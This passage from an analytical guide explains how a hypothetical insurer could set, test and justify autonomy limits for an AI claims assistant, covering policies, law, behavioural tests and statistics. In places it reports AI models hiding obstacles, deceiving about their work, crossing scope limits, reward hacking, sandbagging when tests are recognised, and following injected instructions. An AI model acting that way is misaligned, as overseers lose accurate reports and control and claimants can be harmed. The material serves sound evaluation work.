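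OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) are shorter and leave more to the customer. They prohibit "automation of high-stakes actions in sensitive areas without human review", and the areas include insurance and medicine. The rule covers decisions, transactions and anything else that materially affects someone's rights, safety, access to essential services or similarly important interests. The policies also prohibit building or offering a tool that gives other people tailored advice requiring a licence, unless a licensed professional is appropriately involved. They also prohibit implying that the AI holds professional credentials.

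The licensing rule matters less for an assistant used by claims handlers than for one used by the public. If the invented insurer offered claimants a chatbot that advised them whether they had legal grounds to appeal, the insurer might well need to involve a lawyer. The rule on high-stakes actions would apply to the insurer's denials with or without such a chatbot.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
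| Who must review a denial? | A qualified person with authority to change it | A person, whose qualifications the policy does not specify |
| Must the organisation tell the claimant that it used AI? | Yes | No explicit rule for decisions |
| Are internal summaries covered? | No, unless the summary is itself the final recommendation | No explicit exclusion; the test is whether a step materially affects someone |
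| Can AI pay a claim without review? | Yes, where the law permits | No explicit exception |

Anthropic's exception for favourable decisions lets a model pay an insurance claim, or approve coverage for care that a clinician has ordered, without human review. A partial approval, a reduced amount or an approval with conditions does not qualify. Similarly, section 37 of Germany's Federal Data Protection Act allows automated decisions under an insurance contract if the insurer grants the person's request. Treating approvals differently is sound as far as the claimant is concerned, because she may go without treatment if her claim is wrongly denied, whereas a mistaken payment costs the insurer money.

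However, if the assistant pays straightforward claims by itself and sends the rest to handlers, they will soon learn that they receive only claims the assistant would not approve, and may start to treat a referral as advice to deny. An insurer that used the exception would need to tell handlers that a referral is not a judgment on the claim, and monitor whether they begin to deny claims more often.

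Both providers have widened their rules, which shows why a permission should expire. In an earlier *Usage Policy update*, Anthropic said that its high-risk requirements applied only when a model's outputs were consumer-facing. An insurer could reasonably have concluded that advice to its own handlers was exempt. The new policy drops this limit and applies to anyone who uses the company's products to make a high-risk recommendation. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025) prohibited automating high-stakes "decisions" without review, and the new version replaces "decisions" with "actions".

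Customers had little time to adjust. Anthropic published its changes on 8 October, five weeks before they took effect, in its *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026), and OpenAI gave thirty days' notice. The invented insurer should record in each permission which version of the policy it relied on, and assign someone to read the next one. It should not assume that it complies with the policy because the software works. Providers block some outputs automatically, but Anthropic states that a block does not by itself mean that a customer has broken the policy. The absence of a block does not by itself show that the customer has followed it, either.

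### The ceilings for the invented insurer

If the invented insurer sells private policies in both Germany and California and uses a model from one of these two providers, only one of its three tasks has a firm limit on how much authority the model can be given.

| Task | Ceiling | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Acknowledging a claim | None, if the letter only confirms receipt | The insurer's own rating decides |
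| Summarising a claim file | None on writing summaries, but a summary may not stand in for the clinical history where the law requires a professional to consider it | SB 1120 |
| Recommending a denial | L1: the assistant may at most advise a qualified person, who makes the decision | SB 1120 for medical necessity; GDPR Article 22; both providers' policies |

While these rules stand, the assistant cannot rise above L1 of *The Security Autonomy Matrix* for denials, whatever its test results. California law reserves the determination for a licensed professional, even if the assistant's error rate is far below that of the insurer's own doctors.

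These rules limit how much authority the insurer may give the assistant, but they do not require it to give that much. The insurer currently does not let the assistant recommend denials, even to a person. This is stricter than the rules require, and the insurer may keep that limit for as long as it likes.

The limits on the assistant's authority also determine who must review its recommendations. An experienced claims handler could review a recommendation to deny a claim because the policy had lapsed, but in California only someone with a suitable licence could make the final decision that a treatment was medically unnecessary. If the insurer lets the assistant recommend denials on medical grounds, it must send them to a clinician, and it should also run its tests with clinicians.

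Two smaller duties affect tasks with no ceiling. Anthropic requires any consumer-facing agent that communicates directly with people outside the organisation to disclose that it is an AI. It is debatable whether this rule covers an automatic acknowledgement letter, but a disclosure at the foot of the letter would meet it with little effort. Article 22 may also apply to the automatic closing of inactive files, described earlier as a chain of small administrative steps. If those steps end someone's claim and no person has considered it, the insurer has arguably made an automated decision without realising it.

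### Can a firm relabel its way out?

Exemptions for preparatory work give firms a reason to describe recommendations as preparation. A supplier might say its software "organises CVs" when it ranks applicants by predicted performance and recruiters rarely look past the first page. Under the AI Act, the supplier makes the first assessment of whether its system is exempt, and can start selling it without anyone's approval.

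The Act's exemption depends on whether a system poses a significant risk, including by influencing decisions, so a modest name is not enough. Ranking people by predicted performance is also profiling, which rules out the exemption for this supplier. Under the European Commission's text of Article 6, a provider that claims an exemption must also document its assessment before the system goes on the market, register, and give the documents to national authorities on request. The Commission had proposed dropping the registration duty for such providers, but Freshfields report that the duty was kept in the negotiations, although the amended law makes registration less burdensome.

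A more careful firm might split a recommendation among three components, each of which would look preparatory: one to extract the facts, one to match them to the rules, and one to display the matches in red or green. According to Cuatrecasas, the draft guidelines deny the exemptions to any system that is part of a larger one, including one made of AI agents, if the joint outputs materially influence a decision about an individual. Splitting a task into pieces that a person can check, as Tomašev and colleagues suggest, is still good practice, but it doesn't change the legal category if the pieces together amount to advice.

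These safeguards share a weakness: they depend on somebody checking. A register records what a provider claims about its system but does not test the claim. The Act also starts from the use that the provider intends, but an office may gradually start using a search tool as an adviser. An organisation that changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties, but it may not realise this. The high-risk duties for Annex III systems do not start until December 2027, so there is no record of enforcement to show how well these safeguards work.

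The SCHUFA test is harder to evade because it depends on what people do with an output. A score that banks follow in almost every case counts as a decision, whatever the agency calls it. SB 1120 has a similar effect because it specifies what the licensed professional must consider. If she signs after reading only a summary, the insurer risks violating the law, even if the summary contains no advice.

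Anthropic's policy is more open to interpretation. Its review requirement excludes internal summaries and analysis that are "not the ultimate High-risk AI Recommendation delivered", and an insurer could claim that everything its handlers see is internal analysis. The wording does not rule out that reading, but it is probably wrong. A reviewer always sees the recommendation before the insurer acts on it, so the requirement would apply to almost nothing.

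The invented insurer can protect itself by recording why it treats an output as preparatory, a few real examples, and the roles that rely on such outputs. An auditor could then show several handlers an example without its label and ask what they would do with the claim based on that text alone. If most gave the same answer and pointed to the same sentence, the assistant would be making recommendations, and the ceiling for denials would apply.

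## Testing the behaviours each permission depends on

Law and providers' terms limit how much autonomy a model can have on a task. Within that limit, how much it should get depends on how it behaves when doing the task. A single score for overall quality is a poor guide to this. For example, the hypothetical insurer's assistant could get every name and date right and still give advice that is far too confident. Each behavioural evaluation tests one behaviour, so most permissions require several evaluations.

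### From a permission to a list of tests

The insurer can work out which tests it needs by reading a permission and asking how an output could go wrong. The permission for letters lets the assistant send confirmation that a claim has arrived without a check first. The assistant could state a wrong claim number, add a promise about coverage, or send the standard letter to someone who wrote that she has run out of medicine. Each failure becomes a test, with a set of cases, a right answer for every case, and a scoring rule that staff set before they see any results.

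The list below gives the failures that the test should catch for each of the three tasks. A dash means that the task hardly depends on that behaviour.

| Behaviour | Acknowledging a claim | Summarising a claim file | Recommending a denial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual fidelity | Wrong claim number | A treatment date that is not in the file | A policy clause that does not exist |
| Correct escalation | A standard letter in reply to an urgent plea | No mention that a scan was unreadable | Advice given although a medical record is missing |
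| Completeness | – | The specialist's letter left out | Evidence against denial left out |
| Calibrated confidence | – | – | "90% sure" about advice that is right 70% of the time |
| Resistance to the user's preferred answer | – | – | Advice that changes because the handler expects a denial |
| Consistent treatment of like cases | – | – | Different advice on two claims that differ only in the claimant's name |
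| Obedience to scope | A sentence about what the policy covers | A closing view on whether to pay | Recording the denial instead of recommending it |
| Resistance to hidden instructions | Wording dictated by a document the claimant sent | A favourable slant dictated by text hidden in an invoice | Advice dictated in the same way |

The last two behaviours matter most when a model acts through tools, for example by sending messages or changing records. They also matter when the model only produces text, because it can stray from summarising into giving advice, and anyone who can add a document to a claim file can try to plant an instruction in it.

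The right-hand column describes tests that the insurer would have to run before it allowed recommendations at all.

### Facts, omissions and questions

To test factual fidelity, a checker splits each output into separate statements and looks for each one in the file. The share of correct statements is a misleading score, because a letter with nineteen correct statements and one wrong telephone number still misdirects the claimant. A better measure is the number of outputs with at least one error, with harmful errors counted separately. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes a study in which radiation oncologists assessed the potential harm of GPT-4's draft replies to 100 hypothetical messages from cancer patients. About 7% of the drafts posed a risk of severe harm or death. GPT-4 is now several generations old,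 so the figure is weak evidence about current models, but the method is still good.

A test of completeness needs to start from the file rather than the output. *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough recent example, a Dartmouth study of replies to patients who write to their doctors through a hospital's website. The researchers collected 146,000 conversations, each a patient's message and a clinician's answer, and used nearly all of them as training data. They tested on 700 messages, of which 100 were semi-synthetic, meaning generated from real messages stripped of identifying details.

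For each sentence in the clinician's reply, a second model looks for matching content in the AI's draft. The clinician would have to add any sentence that has no match and delete anything left over in the draft. Recall is the share of the clinician's reply that the draft already contains, and precision is the share of the draft that she could keep. The researchers combine the two into an F1 score, their harmonic mean, which is low if either is low. The matching model agreed with expert annotators 96% of the time.

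A separate classifier sorted sentences by purpose, and on this measure the drafts were very different from what clinicians write. The figures below are shares of replies, averaged over three small models that a hospital could run on its own computers.

| | Clinicians | Models as supplied | Told which themes matter | Trained on past replies | Trained with TADPOLE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks about symptoms | 36% | 2% | 26% | 2% | 29% |
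| Asks about medication | 30% | 5% | 13% | 2% | 20% |
| Gives a medical assessment | 34% | 89% | 94% | 23% | 28% |

TADPOLE, the team's own method, trains a model on pairs of better and worse drafts built around those themes. Training on 144,000 real conversations left questions about symptoms at 2%, while describing the themes in the prompt raised them to 26%. The classifier makes far too few mistakes to explain gaps this large.

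Leaving a question out of a reply to a patient can change the outcome. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* gives the example of a 32-year-old woman who took a drug for acid reflux and complained of constant nausea. The AI's draft suggested a change of diet, whereas the physician asked whether she might be pregnant.

The drafts also left clinicians with a lot of editing. The best commercial model, Gemini 2.5 Pro with the themes in its prompt, scored 0.26, and the best small model with TADPOLE scored 0.25. Seegmiller and colleagues read these scores as a 25–26% reduction in edits, assuming that additions and deletions take equal effort. That assumption favours the models, because deleting a sentence is usually easier than noticing that a question is missing. Tim Burdick, a family doctor and co-author, guesses that drafts would bring a substantial benefit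 only if physicians had to edit less than 30% of the content. Nobody measured editing time. Patient Care Online's *AI Drafts for Patient Portal Replies* (2026) points out that the data came from a single health system and that the announcement gave no patient outcomes.

A low score in this study does not always mean a bad draft, since one clinician's reply scored only 0.24 when the researchers used it as the draft for another. The invented insurer should therefore not score summaries by how closely they resemble one handler's summary. Several handlers could agree on the facts that decide each test claim, and the insurer could score the assistant's summary by the share of those facts it includes. A summary that omits a decisive fact should fail, however many minor ones it contains.

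A test of whether the assistant escalates correctly must include both ordinary cases and cases it should pass to a person. The test needs one score for cases the assistant should have passed on but didn't, and another for cases it passed on needlessly. With only the first score, an assistant that escalated everything would get full marks.

A model that meets an obstacle also has to report it. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes tests of whether models conceal or misrepresent obstacles that stop them from completing a task. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), which covers the model's safety tests, calls such concealment or misrepresentation "blocker deception". The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes the card's finding that both GPT-6.2 models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles when reporting their work. For example, an insurer's assistant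 could write a summary without mentioning the four pages it could not read.

### Testing advice

To test an assistant's recommendations, the insurer needs to know the right answers, and its past decisions are a poor source for them. If claim handlers wrongly denied some treatments for years, an assistant that repeated their mistakes would score well. The hypothetical insurer could instead have several qualified people decide each test claim independently, without seeing the original decision. It could also include claims where an appeal overturned a denial.

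**Calibrated confidence** means that a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. Of the recommendations it makes with 90% confidence, about nine in ten should be correct. The simplest test groups answers by stated confidence and compares each group with its actual success rate. The Brier score, a common single measure, is the average squared difference between the stated probability that an answer is correct and the outcome, counted as 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is not. A mistake made with 90% confidence adds a penalty of 0.81 before averaging, more than twice the 0.36 for a mistake made with 60% confidence.

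Good calibration alone does not make advice useful. An assistant that was right 80% of the time and marked every recommendation "80% sure" would be perfectly calibrated, but a handler could not tell which recommendations to doubt. The insurer should also check whether the assistant's confidence is lower on the cases it gets wrong.

**Resistance to the user's preferred answer** is easy to test by giving the assistant three copies of the same file: one with no comment, one with a note that the handler expects to pay the claim, and one with a note that she expects to deny it. The score is the share of files on which the advice changes, with changes from right to wrong counted separately. Some copies should instead add a new fact that warrants different advice, because otherwise a model that never changes its advice would pass.

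An assistant may slant even a summary to please the user. If a claims handler asks for "the reasons to deny this claim", the assistant may leave out the reasons to pay it.

Testing for **consistent treatment of like cases** also requires pairs of files that are identical except for something that should not matter, such as the claimant's name, her postcode or the quality of her English. Language models can give different answers to the same question, so the insurer should first run unaltered files several times to see how much the advice varies by chance. Variation beyond that level is evidence of unequal treatment, especially if it repeatedly disadvantages the same people.

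Published scores for these three behaviours would help the insurer choose a model, but they could not replace its own tests, because a model that is well calibrated on examination questions may be badly calibrated on this insurer's exclusions for experimental therapies.

### Scope and hidden instructions

A test of whether the assistant stays within its authority must give it a reason to exceed that authority, such as a task it can't complete with the access it has. The insurer could ask for a complete summary when one hospital record is in a folder the assistant may not open. The assistant should summarise the other records and report that one is missing. The score is the share of runs in which it opens the folder or tries to. To test limits on what the assistant may write, a handler could ask in the middle of a summary whether she should pay the claim.

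Model developers run similar tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has separate sections on respecting an automatic reviewer, respecting warnings, and declining to exploit a honeypot (a planted temptation) while working on hard problems.

A related fault is reward hacking, in which a model exploits a gap in the scoring to get a high mark without doing the task. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*, the testing company Gray Swan measured rates from 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra, across 25 scenarios, to 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. An assistant that had to fill in every line of the summary template described earlier could write "no evidence found" beside a condition without searching the file, so some test files should contain evidence that is easy to miss.

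To test a model's resistance to hidden instructions, known as indirect prompt injection, testers plant commands in documents the model reads and count how often it follows them. Gray Swan tried fifteen attacks, and success rates varied widely by model, from 2.3% against Google's Gemini 4 Argon to 94.3% against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Even the lowest rate is still a risk for an organisation that receives thousands of documents from strangers. If each planted document had an independent 2.3% chance of success, someone who sent thirty would have about an even chance of succeeding at least once.

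### Whether behaviours can be judged separately

Task-by-task permission assumes that a model's faults are fairly specific to each task, so that good results on letters can justify leaving its letters unchecked, however it performs on denials. Good evidence shows that performance varies from task to task. In one study that Hu and colleagues reviewed, GPT-4 gave appropriate and complete answers to all of 20 simple administrative questions from vascular medicine, but to only 75% of 20 complex medical ones. In another, specialists judged between 54% and 90% of its replies to eye patients appropriate, depending on the subspecialty. In the Dartmouth results, performance was also uneven within a single kind of letter. The small models expressed empathy in 94% of replies, more often than clinicians did, but hardly ever asked about symptoms.

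These differences justify separate tests, but experiments on emergent misalignment suggest that a fault in one task may still affect the others. In these experiments, researchers fine-tune a model, training it further on a small set of examples, and this narrow training makes it misbehave on unrelated subjects. Betley and colleagues showed this effect by training models on insecure computer code, among other material.

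*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports an example relevant to insurers, in which researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.3-70B, an openly available model from Meta, on risky financial data. The model's rate of misaligned answers, meaning answers that depart from what its developers would want, rose from zero to 40.7%. Its score on MASK, a test of honesty, fell from 56.3% to 46.2%.

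The researchers then altered the model's internal activity as it generated text, to push it towards honesty. One method raised its honesty score to 79.4%, well above the original model's, but 24.2% of its answers were still misaligned. Anyone who tested only honesty would have concluded that the repaired model was better than the original.

In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that misbehaviour of this kind also spreads unevenly, varying from one test question to the next. None of the training schedules they tried produced a strong run that learned the narrow task equally well and stayed better aligned elsewhere. The internal changes that training caused on training questions overlapped moderately to highly with those on unrelated test questions, which would help to explain why the misbehaviour spreads.

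The researchers chose harmful training data to produce the effect, so an insurer should not expect anything like 40.7% from ordinary use. The experiments are most relevant if the insurer does its own fine-tuning. If it trained the assistant on old claim decisions to improve its recommendations, and some of those decisions were callous or wrong, the damage might appear in letters that nobody reads. After such training, the insurer would need to retest every task with a wide range of questions.

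OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October 2026, shows that behaviours can also conflict. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, internal tests found the model better than before at completing complex tasks but worse at staying within users' limits. It sometimes carried on without asking permission, and it used outside tools even when that could be unsafe. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) adds that it showed more deceptive behaviour than its predecessor and in some tests did not accurately disclose what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between keeping a model within its scope and letting it push through obstacles. The press reports give no failure rates, so outsiders cannot judge how large the decline was.

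OpenAI's decision to cancel GPT-6.1 Astra's release does not prove that one bad result should rule out a model for every use, because OpenAI was considering a general-purpose product for uses it could not foresee, whereas an insurer can confine a model to letters. OpenAI's later decision was also less strict. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* reported that the company would keep the same base model and use further training to reward the right behaviour. In November it released GPT-6.2 Astra, as Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reported, despite the greater tendency to omit obstacles.

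A combined score might have hidden GPT-6.1's problem, because better task completion could have offset worse obedience. The sensible approach is to measure each behaviour separately and look at all the results before granting any one permission. If the assistant starts completing many more tasks, for instance, that is a reason to rerun the tests of scope.

### When one failure should lower every permission

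Most failures should affect the assistant's permissions only for tasks that rely on the same skill. If the assistant keeps misreading one exclusion clause, its summaries and recommendations are in doubt, but its letters that only confirm receipt are not. A wider response is right when a failure undermines the evidence for the other permissions.

The most serious failure is a false report by the assistant about its own work. For example, it might say that it compared a summary with every document when the access log shows that it opened only half of them. Staff may have relied on similar statements when they approved other tasks. Such statements are unreliable whether or not the model "meant" to deceive anyone.

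The insurer should respond in the same way if the assistant crosses a limit stated clearly in its instructions, such as by opening a forbidden folder to finish a summary. All its permissions contain limits, and crossing one is evidence that it may ignore others when they get in the way of a task. If the instruction was ambiguous, the insurer should correct the wording and repeat the test before drawing that conclusion.

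The remaining case is a new failure that appears after the provider updates the model or the insurer fine-tunes it. The earlier results come from a model that the insurer no longer uses, and the emergent-misalignment experiments give a reason to suspect that the change also affected tasks that seem unrelated to it.

The assistant could stay in use even with every permission lowered. For example, a person could approve each letter until the assistant had passed its tests again. The extra work would be tolerable for a few days, and much better than finding out later that the fault was general.

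### What a passed test leaves open

A model may behave differently because it recognises a test. OpenAI's researchers call this evaluation awareness, and thezvi quotes the company's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of it than GPT-6 Astra. He argues that an unchanged score can therefore hide a decline. He also suspects that the model sensed some tests of dangerous knowledge and underperformed on them, deliberately or not. This is his own interpretation of mixed results, and the OpenAI findings he quotes do not confirm it.

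Tests can also make a model look worse than it is in real use. In a study that OpenAI describes, models that often reasoned about what a test was looking for respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Models with better test scores still tended to do better in real use. If these findings hold more widely, test results are more reliable for choosing between two models than for predicting how often either will fail in real use.

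According to OpenAI, models get better at spotting artificial data, inconsistent replies from tools, and obstacles that seem designed to provoke a particular behaviour. The invented insurer can avoid some of these clues by building tests from closed claims, replacing the personal details but keeping the format and scanning faults of live files. It could also add test claims to the ordinary queue, with safeguards to stop any letter from going out. The assistant may still notice that it is being tested.

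Unrealistic cases can distort results even if a model does not detect that it is being tested. In the Dartmouth study, the small models as supplied scored 0.10 on one set of real messages and 0.16 on the semi-synthetic set. The two sets had different messages and reference replies, so realism may not explain the whole gap. The researchers tested the commercial models only on the semi-synthetic set, to protect patients' privacy, and Gemini's 26% might well have been lower on real messages.

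A test also covers only the setup the insurer tested. The assistant's behaviour depends on its instructions, its tools, and how software feeds it documents, as well as on the model. A provider's excellent score for resisting hidden instructions may not carry over to an office where the software pastes scanned invoices straight into the assistant's instructions.

Finally, fixed tests cover only failures that somebody has already thought of. OpenAI supplements its fixed tests with observations from real use and with AI agents that try to provoke misbehaviour. An insurer can do something similar on a smaller scale by giving experienced handlers an afternoon to try to make the assistant fail, then adding whatever they find to the next round of tests. Handlers know which hospitals send illegible records and which policy clauses confuse new staff, and a model's developer is unlikely to have tested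 for either.

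## How much evidence a permission needs

Suppose the invented insurer has tested its assistant on sixty claim files and found no mistakes. Whether the insurer can stop checking the assistant's work depends on what a check costs, how many mistakes checks catch and how much harm an uncaught mistake does. From estimates of these, the insurer can calculate how low the error rate must be for each task, and then how many test cases it needs to show that the rate is that low.

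### The break-even error rate

Let p be the share of outputs that contain an error, and L the average loss from an uncaught error, including harm to both the claimant and the insurer. Without review, the average loss per case is pL.

A review costs c per case and catches a share r of the errors, the catch rate. The errors that the reviewer misses cost (1 − r)pL per case, so the average total with review is c + (1 − r)pL. Dropping review is cheaper when

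pL < c + (1 − r)pL

which simplifies to rpL < c. The break-even error rate is therefore

p* = c / (rL)

Below this rate, a review costs more than the harm it prevents. The table applies the formula to the insurer's three tasks. All the figures are invented, including the catch rate of 0.6 for each task. A later section gives measured catch rates.

| Task | Cost of a review (c) | Cost of an uncaught error (L) | Break-even error rate (p*) |
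|---|---|---|---|
| Acknowledging a claim | $4 | $50 | 13% |
| Summarising a claim file | $12 | $400 | 5% |
| Recommending a denial | $60 | $15,000 | 0.67% |

If 1% of denial recommendations were wrong, errors would cost $150 per case without review. With review, the total would be $120, including $60 for the reviewer's time and $60 for the errors she missed. At an error rate of 0.5%, the totals would be $75 without review and $90 with it. The row for denials is only for comparison, because the law and providers' terms rule out unreviewed denials at any error rate. Even without those rules, the standard for denials would be much stricter than the one for letters, which can have twenty times the error rate before review is worth its cost.

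Testers must count the same errors that the cost estimate covers. If L is the average cost of errors that mislead a handler, counting misspelt street names would make the assistant seem worse than it is.

The estimate for summaries is the least certain of the three. If one uncaught error in forty led to a wrongful denial costing $15,000, those denials alone would account for $375 of the $400 average. If one in ten did, L would be at least $1,500, and the break-even rate would fall to 1.3% or less. Before it stops checking summaries, the insurer should trace some past omissions to see how many changed the decision.

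If reviewers caught only 30% of errors instead of 60%, all three break-even rates would double, so under the formula, careless reviewing strengthens the case for having no review. A poor review is worth less money, but it doesn't make the assistant any safer. The formula compares only review and no review, and the insurer has other options, such as improving the review or leaving the task to people. It also leaves out mistakes that reviewers introduce. If they sometimes "correct" a summary that was right, the insurer should add the cost of those mistakes to c.

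### Why a published capability score cannot settle it

A published measure of what a model can do would be a convenient source for the error rate. One of the best known is the time horizon, which the Berkeley research nonprofit METR estimates for leading models. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR gives AI agents tasks for which it has estimated how long a human expert needs, then fits a curve that predicts an agent's chance of success from that time. The 50% time horizon is the task length, in human time, at which the curve predicts a 50% chance of success.

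In May 2026 METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, with a horizon of at least 16 hours at 50% success. The horizon at 80% success was about 3.1 hours (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 6.7 hours), according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, a secondary page that takes the figure from METR's data file.

An 80% success rate is too low for a model like this to write summaries unchecked, even though a handler can probably summarise most claim files in under three hours. The 20% failure rate is above the break-even rate even for letters, and is thirty times the break-even rate for denials. METR does not report a 99% horizon because that would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. Even 99% success would leave too many errors for denials.

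METR's tasks also differ from claims work. They are self-contained tasks that a program can score, mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work. Success varies even among METR's tasks of similar length. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

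The time people take on a task is an uneven measure of its difficulty for an AI. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) re-analysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AIs and found that difficulty for an AI hardly rises between tasks that take people two minutes and those that take thirty. Raising an AI's time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. An insurer cannot simply infer a model's reliability on short tasks from its record on long ones.

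OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) shows how much an average success rate can mislead, even within a single company. The company's agents completed an estimated 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. In a separate breakdown by type of work, they succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, 35% at launching them, and 25% at writing code for the systems that run finished models.

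Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published METR's newer assessment, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, on 20 November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, the update added much longer and more open-ended tasks, and models remained weaker at judgment than at coding. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of them useful. Deciding whether a treatment was medically necessary also takes judgment, so a high coding score is poor evidence of how well a model would handle denials.

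### How many clean cases are enough

If the true error rate is p and the test cases are independent of one another, the chance that n cases in a row are free of errors is (1 − p)ⁿ. The insurer can ask which error rate would make such a clean run only 5% likely. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 and solving for p gives the 95% upper bound:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. If the true rate were above the bound, a clean run of that length would happen less than 5% of the time. The probability that the rate is below the bound also depends on what the insurer had reason to believe before the test, so it is not necessarily 95%.

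To justify dropping review on this standard, the insurer needs enough cases to bring the upper bound down to the break-even rate.

| Task | Break-even error rate | Cases needed if none has an error | Cases needed if one has an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acknowledging a claim | 13% | 21 | 34 |
| Summarising a claim file | 5% | 59 | 93 |
| Recommending a denial | 0.67% | 448 | about 710 |

The sixty clean files would be just enough for summaries if the insurer trusts its $400 estimate, but they would be far too few for denials. Even fifty clean denials are compatible with an error rate of 5.8%, almost nine times the break-even rate.

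A good model can easily fail a test of this kind. If its true error rate on denials were 0.1%, well below break-even, it would still have a 36% chance of making at least one error in 448 cases. If the insurer instead tested 710 cases and allowed one error, the same model would pass 84% of the time. The insurer must choose the plan before it sees any results.

Using the upper bound is a choice about the burden of proof, not a requirement of the cost formula. Someone who cared only about average cost would compare the break-even rate with the expected error rate. If every error rate from 0 to 100% had seemed equally likely before the test, the expected rate after n clean cases would be 1/(n + 2), and 18 clean summaries would be enough instead of 59. The stricter standard seems right when the insurer saves money by skipping the review and errors harm the claimant. It matters less for letters,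 where the harm is small and audits of live letters will soon add evidence.

An organisation may also set a limit without the formula for an error it wants almost never to happen. A limit of 1 in 10,000 needs about 30,000 clean cases. If an expert took twenty minutes to grade each one, the grading would take 10,000 hours, or about six years of one person's work. Few offices could do this, and the provider would have replaced the model before they finished. For errors like these, the organisation has to limit the damage in other ways, for example by narrowing what the model may write or by giving one step to a person.

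### Why a clean run can be worth less than it looks

The bound assumes that the cases are independent, but real claims often are not. Ten claims under the same policy clause are closer to one test of whether the assistant can read that clause than to ten separate tests. Statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of cases by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of cases in each batch and ρ is the correlation between errors within a batch. ρ is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if each batch is either all right or all wrong.

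With batches of ten and a correlation of 0.2, the divisor is 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8. The 448 clean denials then count as only 160, and the upper bound rises from 0.67% to about 1.9%. The insurer would need about 1,250 clean cases, in batches of the same size, to bring the bound back to 0.67%. It cannot estimate the correlation from a clean run, because there are no errors to compare. It can use earlier tests in which the assistant made mistakes, or avoid much of the problem by drawing cases from many hospitals and clauses.

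An assistant can also pass by luck if its results are checked repeatedly. Suppose its error rate on letters is 20%, and a manager restarts the count after every error, waiting for 21 correct letters in a row. That run will eventually come, on average after about 540 letters, which a busy claims office might send in a few days. The manager would then seem to have sound evidence that the error rate is below 13%.

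A more honest routine can have the same fault. If the insurer tests a model, rewrites its instructions after a failure, and tests it again on new cases, a model at the break-even rate has a 5% chance of passing each time. Over ten attempts, the chance of at least one pass would be 40% if the rewriting never helped. The insurer can limit this chance by fixing the number of attempts beforehand and dividing the 5% between them. Five attempts at 1% each keep the total within 5%, but each test on denials would then need 689 clean cases instead of 448.

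Rare kinds of case are easy to miss altogether. If 2% of claims concern experimental therapies, a random sample of 448 will contain about nine of them, and nine clean cases are compatible with an error rate of up to 28%. To collect 448 such claims by random sampling, the insurer would have to go through about 22,400 files. Selecting them deliberately takes much less work, and the insurer can then report their results separately and weight them by their share of all claims in the overall estimate. Handlers usually know which groups to select, such as claims with handwritten records or long correspondence in another language.

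The count also depends on how accurately people or software grade the recommendations. If graders notice only 80% of the assistant's errors, the insurer needs about 560 denials with no detected errors instead of 448. A grader who wrongly faults 1% of correct recommendations would reject four or five out of 448 even if the assistant made no mistakes, so a second qualified person should review every case a grader marks wrong.

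A model used as a grader has the same limits. The matching model in the Dartmouth study disagreed with experts 4% of the time, which is six times the break-even rate for denials. METR had a more extreme scoring problem with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Metavert reports that METR's estimate of the model's time horizon was about 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. METR did not regard any of its figures for the model as robust.

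For some tasks, experts disagree about the right answer. If qualified reviewers reach different conclusions on one denial in ten, an error rate of 0.67% has no clear meaning across the whole set. The insurer could estimate the rate on claims where the reviewers agree and send the kinds they dispute to a person.

### Granting authority only when the model is confident

An assistant that makes too many errors overall may still be reliable on easy cases. Selective prediction takes advantage of this by having the system answer only when a confidence score is above a threshold. Otherwise the system abstains, which for the insurer would mean escalating the case to a handler. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) defines the two quantities to watch: coverage, the share of cases the system answers, and selective risk, its average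 loss on those cases.

Suppose 8% of the assistant's summaries contain an error, which is above the 5% break-even rate, but the error rate is only 3% among the 60% of summaries with the highest confidence. The insurer could stop checking that 60% and keep checking the rest, of which 15.5% would contain an error.

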